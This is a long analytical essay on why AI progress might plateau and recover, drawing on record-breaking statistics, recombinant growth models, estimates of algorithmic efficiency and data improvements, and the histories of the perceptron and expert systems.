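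This version of the model fits chips badly. Chip density grew about five times as fast as the research behind it, so *a* would have to be about 0.2. About 63 per cent of records would then be at least tenfold improvements, but no single idea in chipmaking raised density that much. Either many separate improvements multiplied together, or each success brought better ideas within reach.

The lecture note *Innovation as a search process* shows how progress depends on whether better ideas come within reach. The share of discoveries that improve on current technology is (X/A)^a, where A is the quality of the current technology and X is the lowest quality a new discovery can have. With *a* = 2, one discovery in 100 is an improvement when A is ten times X, but only one in 400 is when A is twenty times X. If X stays fixed, a constant number of researchers therefore makes progress ever more slowly.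 But if researchers learn from each advance, so that X stays at half of A, a quarter of their discoveries are always improvements, and the same number of researchers can sustain steady growth. In chips, researchers did not learn enough from each advance to sustain progress without extra effort.

### How often a search stalls

After *n* draws, the chance that the next one is a record is 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Adding these chances gives the expected number of records, the same sum as for the light bulbs. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, the statistician Ned Glick calculated that 1,000 draws yield 7.49 records on average and a million draws only 14.39. He checked the theory against 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, counting record highs and lows and reading each series both forwards and backwards. The model predicted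 4.76 records per series, and the average over 48 series was 4.77.

The chance of a long stall follows from the same reasoning. The chance that no record occurs between draw *n* and draw *m* is

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (m − 1)/m = n/m

because every other term cancels. After 100 draws, there is a 50 per cent chance that the next 100 will bring no improvement, and a 10 per cent chance that the next 900 won't either.

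How long this takes in years depends on how fast people make draws. If the total number of draws doubles every year, *m* is always twice *n*, so half of all years bring no record, and one in eight three-year periods brings none. If the number of draws per year is fixed, the gaps between records grow longer. After ten years, the chance that the next year brings no record is 91 per cent, and after fifty years it is 98 per cent. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Records in Sequences of Random Variables* illustrates the fixed case with the hottest temperature of each year. On average, a person has seen two records by the age of 4, a third by 11, a fourth by 31 and a fifth by 83.

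Plateaus are therefore normal even when much better ideas remain. A stall also gives no information about the tail, since the chance of a record is the same for all three distributions, but the size of the improvements differs. On average, each record closes half of the remaining distance to the maximum in the uniform case, adds a constant amount in the exponential case, and multiplies the best result by a constant factor in the power-law case. A decline in the size of a stalled field's last few advances is therefore better evidence that it is near its limit than the length of the stall.

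A lucky early discovery can also cause a long plateau, because it is hard to beat. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) proved that after a large number of draws, K, from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is 1/K multiplied by a random factor that averages one. After 1,000 draws the chance is one in 1,000 on average, but about 18 per cent of the time the best idea so far is so good that the chance is below one in 5,000.

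Scott Alexander's 25 per cent estimate comes from the rule *t*/(*a* + *t*), where *a* is the time since the last advance. In this model, with a fixed number of draws per year, the chance of a record within *t* years has the same form, but *a* is the age of the whole search, and the time since the last record makes no difference. If researchers have searched at a constant pace for 70 years, the chance of a record within the next three is 3/73, or about 4 per cent. If total draws double every year, it is 7/8, or about 88 per cent. Alexander's estimate lies between these two, but it does not account for how many ideas researchers are testing. It also concerns advances as important as the transformer, which are rarer than ordinary records.

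A whole field can progress smoothly even if each part of it often stalls. Kortum assumed a very large number of products, each with its own records, so that luck averages out. If a technology has 20 independent parts and each has a 50 per cent chance of no improvement in a given year, all 20 stall together about once in a million years. AI would need a similar structure, with many independent parts, to advance as steadily as computing power. If the parts shared a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, they would stall at the same time.

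If the draws continue, *n*/*m* falls towards zero and another record is certain to arrive. This confirms the weakest claim, that progress eventually resumes, but when the tail is bounded, later records add little. After a thousand draws from a uniform distribution, the best result is on average about a thousandth of the range below the maximum, and the next record closes on average half of that gap.

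### Combining old ideas into new ones

So far each idea has counted as a separate draw, but many inventions combine existing ideas. Forty techniques can form 9,880 different groups of three. A forty-first technique adds 780 more, because it can join any pair of the original forty. If a combination can include any number of techniques, forty techniques allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a forty-first doubles that number.

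This difference matters a great deal when the tail is exponential. If researchers test every group of three techniques, adding a forty-first technique raises the number of draws by 8 per cent and the expected best by only 0.08. If they could test every possible subset, the forty-first technique and each one after it would raise the expected best by 0.69. Recombining a few techniques at a time therefore speeds up a slow search somewhat, while testing every subset, if that were feasible, would turn logarithmic progress into steady progress.

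*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) emphasises the difficulty of testing ideas. It compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. New crosses multiply so quickly that possible ideas never run short, and the limit is the capacity to turn them into usable ones. For example, a laboratory that tests 1,000 combinations a day could test every group of three from 40 ideas in ten days, but would need three million years to test combinations of every size. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends Weitzman's model by making the amount of research an economic decision.

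In AI, testing ideas depends heavily on experimental compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for training the released model. If Weitzman is right, a large backlog of untried combinations of ideas will not shorten a plateau unless developers have enough experimental compute to work through it. A plateau caused by a shortage of computing power would be especially hard to escape, because the shortage would also reduce the number of tests.

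Jones reached a more optimistic conclusion by combining the models of Kortum and Weitzman. He imagined a cookbook of every recipe that can be made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either included or left out, so there are 2^N recipes. Researchers add ingredients and learn how good each new recipe is. If N grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best one can also improve by a constant percentage each year, even if the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail. The following table shows what happens to the best recipe in the long run if the number of ingredients grows by 4 per cent a year.

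| Tail of the distribution | How the best of K draws grows | Long-run growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (used to model human lifespans) | log(log K) | Percentage growth fades to zero |
| Normal (the bell curve) | √(log K) | 2% a year |
| Exponential | log K | 4% a year |
| Lognormal (a bell curve for the logarithm) | e^√(log K) | Keeps accelerating |
| Power law | K^(1/a) | Explosive |

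The answer depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. Only an intermediate group of distributions gives steady growth, although it includes several of the most familiar ones. Nobody has measured the tail for AI ideas, so recombination could in theory lead to anything from a gradual slowdown to explosive growth.

Jones tested his version against Kortum's by counting inventions. In Kortum's model the tail is heavy, so improvements are large and a constant number of them is enough for steady growth. In Jones's the tail is thin, so each improvement is small and the number has to keep rising. Patent counts did rise, and in 2019 the United States granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to American inventors. Under Kortum's model, the increase in patents would have raised economic growth about eightfold, which did not happen.

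Changes in patent law might account for some of this increase, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the century, though it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970. Jones admits that none of these measures is solid, but they fit better with progress through many small improvements than through a few large ones. That would make long plateaus in a whole field less likely as long as new ingredients keep becoming available.

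Even in this model, steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. If a constant number of researchers adds ten ingredients every year, N grows by 10 per cent a year when it is 100 but by only 5 per cent when it is 200. With an exponential tail, the best recipe's percentage growth falls in the same way. Jones allows that existing ingredients may make new ones easier to find, but he assumes that this effect is too weak to sustain constant growth without more researchers.

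One objection is that nobody can evaluate 2^N recipes. At a seminar on such calculations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can reject chicken ice cream without making it. Chess grandmasters similarly find good moves while ignoring nearly all possible lines of play. In one version of Jones's model, the number of ideas that beat all earlier ones stays constant per researcher, so each person would need to study only a manageable number closely. This works if experts can recognise bad combinations with little effort. If recognising them requires resource-intensive tests, Weitzman's limit applies again.

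### When one idea depends on another

Researchers usually start from the best existing method and change something, so each new idea they try depends on earlier ones. In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model of this kind of search, originally for evolution. He pictured designs as a landscape in which similar designs are neighbours and better designs stand higher. A local search changes one feature at a time and keeps the change only if it improves the design.

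A search that tests one change at a time can get stuck when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose an AI model scores 50 with its old network design and training method. A new network design alone lowers the score to 45, and a new training method alone lowers it to 47, but together they raise it to 70. A team that tests each change separately will reject both and stay at 50, however often it repeats the tests.

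Kauffman's model has a setting for how strongly features interact. If each of 30 yes-or-no choices affects quality independently, the landscape has a single peak, and a local search reaches it in at most 30 improvements. If every choice affects every other, neighbouring designs have unrelated quality. A design is a local peak if it is better than all 30 of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1/31. With a billion designs, there are about 35 million such peaks, and a search that starts at a random point typically gets stuck after three or four improvements.

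More of the same effort cannot end a plateau of this kind, so a new record is no longer guaranteed to arrive eventually. Researchers have to change several things at once or start from a different place. In the most rugged landscape, a distant jump is again an independent draw, so from a peak that is better than 99.9 per cent of all designs, only one jump in a thousand leads higher. The less rugged the landscape, the more researchers can learn from neighbouring designs and the less often they need such jumps.

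Some ideas also become possible only after others. Jones points out that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. His model accounts for this without changing the distribution, because each new idea becomes an ingredient for later ones. But prerequisites do affect the timing. If a method needs four inventions in sequence, each takes two years and none is useful alone, then measured performance stays flat for eight years and then jumps, even though the researchers were making progress throughout. If each invention were useful on its own, the same work would appear as a series of smaller steps.

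Training a neural network is close to a continuous search, because the training procedure makes slight adjustments to billions of numbers and can follow a path of small improvements. Choosing which method to use is a more discrete search. The aeroplane did not come from improving carriages, and the transformer does not use the step-by-step processing that earlier language models had relied on. On this view, small changes to today's models might never lead to the method that replaces them.

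However, a break in design need not cause a break in performance. New methods usually start out worse than the established one, improve in some niche, and take over when they are slightly better. The earliest cars offered little advantage over horses. Similarly, researchers had added the transformer's central mechanism, attention, to older translation models about three years before the transformer appeared. Whether a plateau appears between two methods depends largely on whether work on the successor began early, as it did with extreme ultraviolet light.

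### Where AI research departs from the model

AI researchers learn from one another's results, but a model of independent draws assumes they do not. The mathematician John Barrow (2004), in *Outer space*, made the same point about sport. Yelena Isinbayeva broke the women's pole vault world record eight times in one year, because athletes train and refine their technique. Glick cites a comparison in which rainfall records at Oxford were much rarer than records in British athletics. As a test, he notes that a hundred independent draws yield about five records on average, and that the chance of ten or more is below 5 per cent. If a field breaks records more often than this, its researchers are learning or gaining from some other steady trend, and its plateaus should be shorter than the model predicts for the same number of attempts.

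Dependence between draws can also slow progress. If a thousand experiments are a hundred groups of ten near-copies, they give little more than a hundred independent draws. With an exponential tail, the expected best is then about 5.2 instead of 7.5. Jones leaves correlated draws to future research, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation between recipes falls off quickly. It may not in AI if most laboratories are testing variations on the same design.

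How well an AI idea works depends on the computing power available. A method that does worse than its rivals at a small scale may beat them when developers train it with a hundred times as much compute, so growth in computing power can make rejected ideas worth trying again. This makes recovery from a plateau more likely as long as computing power keeps growing, but slower progress in chips would remove one source of good ideas.

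Some draws need far more compute than others, because some ideas can be tested in small experiments while others show their value only in large models. If a developer triples its experimental compute each year, but a convincing test needs four times as much compute as the year before, the number of such tests falls by a quarter every year, and the search slows even as total compute grows. One of the largest uncertainties in any forecast based on these models is whether AI systems can reduce the resources each draw requires.

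Test results are also noisy, whereas researchers in the model learn the exact quality of every idea. Suppose a team tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the random error in its measurements has a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will appear to raise the score by about 2.5 points. Researchers who test more ideas without measuring more accurately will therefore find more false improvements, some of which will disappear when they train a larger model.

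The assumption that only the best idea counts fits AI least well. An AI model can combine a better network design, cleaner data and a faster training method, much as a chip combines better transistors with better wiring. Ten compatible changes that each reduce training cost by a tenth together reduce it by 65 per cent, even if none of them would stand out as a breakthrough. Progress then depends on how many useful ideas researchers find and how well those ideas work together, as well as on how good the best one is. It would be smoother than progress that comes only when a new idea beats the previous best, and would end more gradually as compatible improvements became harder to find.

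## Where better AI algorithms came from and how much room is left

It is hard to tell whether AI has advanced through many compatible improvements or a few large ideas, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement in AI that training compute does not explain, much as economists credit technology with the growth that capital and labour do not explain.

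### Inferring efficiency from what compute leaves unexplained

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for estimating algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that capability is proportional to effective compute and divides it by training compute. If capability has risen 12-fold and training compute fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must have tripled. Test scores need one more step, because they tend to rise by a fixed number of points each time developers multiply compute by ten. Suppose each tenfold increase adds ten points, and a new model with ten times its predecessor's compute scores 15 points higher. Compute explains ten of those points. The other five are equivalent to half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

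Small errors change this answer a lot. If the new model actually used 20 times the compute, compute explains 13 points and the efficiency gain falls to 1.6 times. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast algorithms improve. One is to fix a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models reach the same level, so the estimate may depend on a single pair, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year.

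The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once, which uses more data but depends on the formula being right. In earlier work, Ho assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at the same time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of Ho's.

Some apparent gains in efficiency come from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with only 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps developers catch up with existing models, but it does not help the leading developer go further.

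Scores can also mislead because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. Ho thinks this is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by about two-thirds each year. They considered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

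Later studies measured capability more broadly than by text prediction. In 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues used the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Their main method gave an estimate of sixfold progress a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly the compute needed for a given capability fell, and got a median of 16-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated threefold with a statistical model. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, this time including post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

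| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16× (overall guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |
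| Ho's personal guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges overlap so much that the studies don't clearly disagree, but the choice of figure matters. Over three years, threefold annual improvement compounds to 27-fold, and 16-fold annual improvement to about 4,100-fold.

Scher's figure and the one from direct observation are the most alike, since both describe catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. The 2024 figure measures progress at predicting text, so it leaves out methods such as reasoning training that raise test scores in other ways. The largest gap in all of the figures is post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Ho and a colleague estimated that the gains of early reasoning models on some hard science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using ten times the compute.

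Catch-up progress can be fast even while the frontier is on a plateau. For example, the compute needed to score 60 on a test could fall tenfold a year while the best score stays at 60. The methods behind those savings would raise the best score only if they also helped the largest models, which depends on how their benefit changes with scale.

Ho finds his own guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not very different.

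### A few changes account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They undid one improvement at a time, which is called an ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. They tested the main changes to language models, including changes to the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights) and to the way a model keeps track of word order. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

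The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes in one model. Including published estimates for other advances, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as large.

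Most of the difference seems to come from methods whose benefit grows with scale. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model predicts text better. Some of the loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as training compute, *T*, grows:

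transformer: remaining loss ∝ T^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining loss ∝ T^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on the compute needed. Halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)), so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The fitted curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

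Developers also changed how they divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after its first author, was to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow equally, each becoming about 3.2 times as large, and named the result after its Chinchilla model. Following the old advice wastes more compute at larger scales.

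Extending these curves to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The shares below use logarithms, because the factors multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is about 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. It is very uncertain, because the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the extrapolation extends to roughly 100,000 times more compute. If the true gap between the two exponents is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anything from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. LSTMs may also scale better than the experiments suggest, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers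 and hardly any time on LSTMs.

The ranking of the changes is more certain than the total, because the two largest still account for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Some of the smaller changes may have contributed more than they estimated. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant twofold gain. But according to Forethought's August 2026 analysis, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, two other studies found that the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale.

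By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) attributes gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. It relies on an earlier study for this, whereas Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the changes directly, which makes their evidence better for the pretraining of language models. Their results have little bearing on post-training, which they did not study and where several separate advances may have mattered.

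The result also complicates the view of research as a series of draws of fixed quality, because the transformer became more valuable as developers trained larger models. One discovery in 2017 could therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with an unchanged design improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, given the MIT group's constant twofold gain.

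### If computing power stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what could happen if all algorithmic progress were of this kind:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose a developer has 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 1,000. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100. Raising the quality of the algorithms to a million leaves capability at 100, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling the compute to 20 raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400.

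Now suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms stay ahead of it. Capability then grows 16-fold a year. The usual method divides capability by compute, so it would show algorithms improving fourfold a year, although researchers may have discovered nothing new. If compute then stops growing, capability stops growing too. If capability were simply proportional to effective compute, it would keep growing fourfold a year from better algorithms alone.

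This is a serious problem for the argument that new methods will end a plateau. If the model were right, researchers could not make up for a halt in the growth of computing power by finding better algorithms, however quickly they found them, and progress would resume only when computing power started growing again.

The real world is less extreme than the model, since some of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped at every scale they tried. They estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold in roughly a decade for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which are tiny by current standards. That is around a third a year, slightly slower than Moore's law. Epoch AI also points out that AI capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which would be impossible under a strict version of the model.

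The evidence of progress is stronger when performance is held fixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this gain, which is hard to reconcile with the small improvements in the MIT experiments. Part of the gain may come from programs that keep chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

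Cunningham and colleagues also raise an objection to their own model. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing computing power gave them a reason to look for such methods and the means to test them. If computing power stopped growing now, researchers could turn to methods that make better use of a fixed amount of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

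The reply is plausible, since people tend to search where the rewards are. But it shows only that the past rate of progress at fixed compute may be a poor guide to future progress. University researchers have had small budgets, and good reasons to make the most of them, throughout the period when small-scale efficiency rose by about a third a year. For a redirected search to restore the former pace, the large laboratories would have to do much better than that.

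Gundlach and colleagues warn that a limit on compute would make some methods harder to discover as well as less useful, because their benefit shows only in large training runs. Forethought argues more optimistically that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. A plateau that began for lack of ideas, while compute kept growing, would therefore be easier to escape than one that began because compute stopped growing, since each year would make the undiscovered large-scale methods more valuable and easier to notice.

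### The part that better data played

The usual estimates count everything except compute as algorithmic progress, including better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks better data account for most of this progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with Alibaba's much better Qwen3. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text and aimed that text far more closely at the skills people test.

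Millidge thinks developers have largely replaced barely filtered web pages in their training data with mathematics problems, program code and worked answers, many of them written by other models or by paid experts. He likens older models to a child who wanders into an exam from the jungle, and newer ones to a child with the same natural ability who does far better because its parents have prepared it for that exam since birth. He put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of the newer kind of data, at around $1 billion each.

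He admits he has no detailed evidence and is relying on experience. As a test, he proposes holding compute fixed, training old and new designs on old and new data, and seeing which change makes the bigger difference.

A year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model on every combination of the two. They judged the models by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

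Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold. As in the MIT ablations, improvements that looked large individually produced less in combination.

This experiment supports Millidge, but only at small scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on that text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger, more mixed collection. Forethought cites research suggesting that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design let developers run very large training jobs without failures, a benefit that their measure of efficiency largely misses.

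The MIT result is compatible with theirs, because Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset and measured how well they predicted similar text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. Both studies found only modest gains from changes in model design at small scale. Large efficiency gains came either from the transformer's growing advantage or from better data.

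If data contributed this much, counting untried algorithms is a poor way to judge how soon a plateau would end. Developers can reuse a better algorithm for free, but they have to pay experts for new data on each subject. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and better selection can extract only so much from it. They did not study text written by AI models, which might extend the supply. Millidge thought covering every human skill with purpose-made data would be slow and very expensive, and the need for so much of it made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

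He also saw signs of a shift. Training by trial and error had begun to work, and laboratories were making larger changes to their architectures than they had between 2022 and 2024. He suggested that if easy gains from data run out, better algorithms may take over and keep the trend going. A later Forethought study, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), examines whether data shortages could stop AI progress from accelerating. Its author found no convincing case that they would, but does expect them to slow progress.

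### How much room is left

Older branches of computing show that algorithms can keep improving for decades. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace, which found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Most improvements were small and together formed a fairly smooth curve. Hernandez and Brown found similar progress in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 network, fell 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law would have given about an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

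Grace thought the estimates were optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast. In sorting by comparison, by contrast, the large gains were over within a few years. The five fields are good evidence that long runs of algorithmic progress happen, but not of how often, since they weren't chosen at random.

AI training consists of many parts, and some have little room for improvement. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. A faster kernel lets a developer do more operations with the same chips but does not reduce the number a model needs, so it raises training compute rather than algorithmic efficiency as defined here.

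One part of training can also limit overall efficiency gains, just as the sequential part of a program limits the speedup from extra cores. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute and researchers can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, so fast progress on that process leads to a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt.

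A model's error in predicting text cannot fall below a minimum called the irreducible loss, which published estimates put at about 1.7 to 2.0, depending on the dataset. A plateau near that minimum would mean only that the error had little room left to fall.

No comparable limit is known for learning in general, but the best evidence that today's methods fall well short of one is that people learn from far less data. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would take in 365 million words. OpenWebText, the oldest and smallest dataset in Patel and Han's comparison, contains about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly 20 times as much. Developers now train on datasets thousands of times larger than OpenWebText.

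It is less clear how much optimism about AI algorithms the brain justifies. Part of the learning may have happened in advance through evolution, as the sceptic who compared AI with sorting algorithms argued, and people also learn from sight, touch and action. Learning from less data also doesn't necessarily take less computation, because a brain may do far more processing for each word it hears. A method that needed a hundredth of the data but a hundred times the computation per word would ease a data shortage but use the same amount of training compute. Above all, we can know that a better method exists without knowing how many attempts it will take to find it.

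The highest estimate of the remaining room puts the limit well beyond the brain's efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, suggest that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its effective limits. They measure from the point when AI systems can fully automate AI research, not from today's models.

They got part of this range by asking people how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the brain. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them called the allowance for "all other possible improvements" especially ungrounded. He had included it because a reviewer thought that further fundamental advances were possible, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations. The estimate is therefore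 a summary of informed guesses, and even its lower end is not established.

Davidson and Houlden equate the range with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. That rate includes the growth of computing power. If computing power stayed constant and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same progress would take 13 to 34 years. It would take even longer if algorithms improve more slowly without growing computing power to make use of them.

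## Past stalls in AI and how they ended

AI's own history is the most direct evidence of how long it takes to find better methods, because the field has stalled before. People usually cite four cases: neural networks after 1969, expert systems in the late 1980s, neural networks again in the years before 2012, and the slowdown that newspapers reported in late 2024. For each case, we need to know what stopped improving, on what measure and for how long, and whether a new idea, more computing power or more data ended the stall.

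### Neural networks after the perceptron

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output yes if the total exceeded a threshold. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that it could not compute certain simple functions. According to Senator (2026), whose *Implications for AI Research* compares past AI booms with the present one, researchers then largely abandoned the approach.

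The best-known of these functions is "exclusive or", which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *t*. The answer must be no when both inputs are 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must be yes when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then their sum also exceeds *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1, however much data or computing power is used.

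Adding a middle layer lets a perceptron detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit in that layer detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit answers yes when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the middle layer. A perceptron's output jumps from no to yes at a threshold, so a slight change to a weight usually has no effect and gives no indication of which way to adjust it. Researchers solved this by replacing the jump with a smooth curve and using calculus to work out how much each weight contributes to the error. This method, called backpropagation, became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

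The stall therefore lasted about 17 years, and a new idea, backpropagation, ended it. No standard test existed to measure the stall, but the range of problems that a network could learn to solve had clearly stopped growing. But Paul Werbos had already proposed backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, when few people were working on neural networks and Minsky and Papert had guessed that research on networks with more layers would lead nowhere. For most of the stall, the idea was available but few researchers were willing to try it.

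### The collapse of expert systems

The rest of AI was struggling too. Programs based on logic could not handle the complexity of real problems, and Senator dates the first "AI winter", a period of scarce funding, from the mid-1970s to 1980. Expert systems ended it. They store what specialists know as if-then rules, and a separate program combines the rules to reach a conclusion. One, R1, configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year.

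The main obstacle was the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Expert systems could not learn, so engineers had to extract each rule from a specialist, write it down and keep it up to date. Rules can also interact, and a system with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs that might conflict, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. The systems were unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered and handled incomplete information badly. Even the good ones often saved little work. Senator points out that a program for medical diagnosis did not help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

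Cheaper computing arrived during the stall but did not end it. Companies had built special workstations for expert systems, but general-purpose machines from firms such as Sun soon overtook them and sold for far less. Writing the systems' rules still cost as much as before. Other companies sold the reasoning program without rules, and failed because customers wanted the knowledge the rules contained.

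Senator dates this second winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Expert systems had no shared measure of performance, so the evidence for the winter concerns money and attention. Research papers with "expert system" in the title disappeared from the main American AI conference. But at its sister conference for systems in actual use, four of 18 papers in 1996 had "expert" in the title, about the same share as in 1989. People kept using expert systems after researchers had stopped trying to improve them.

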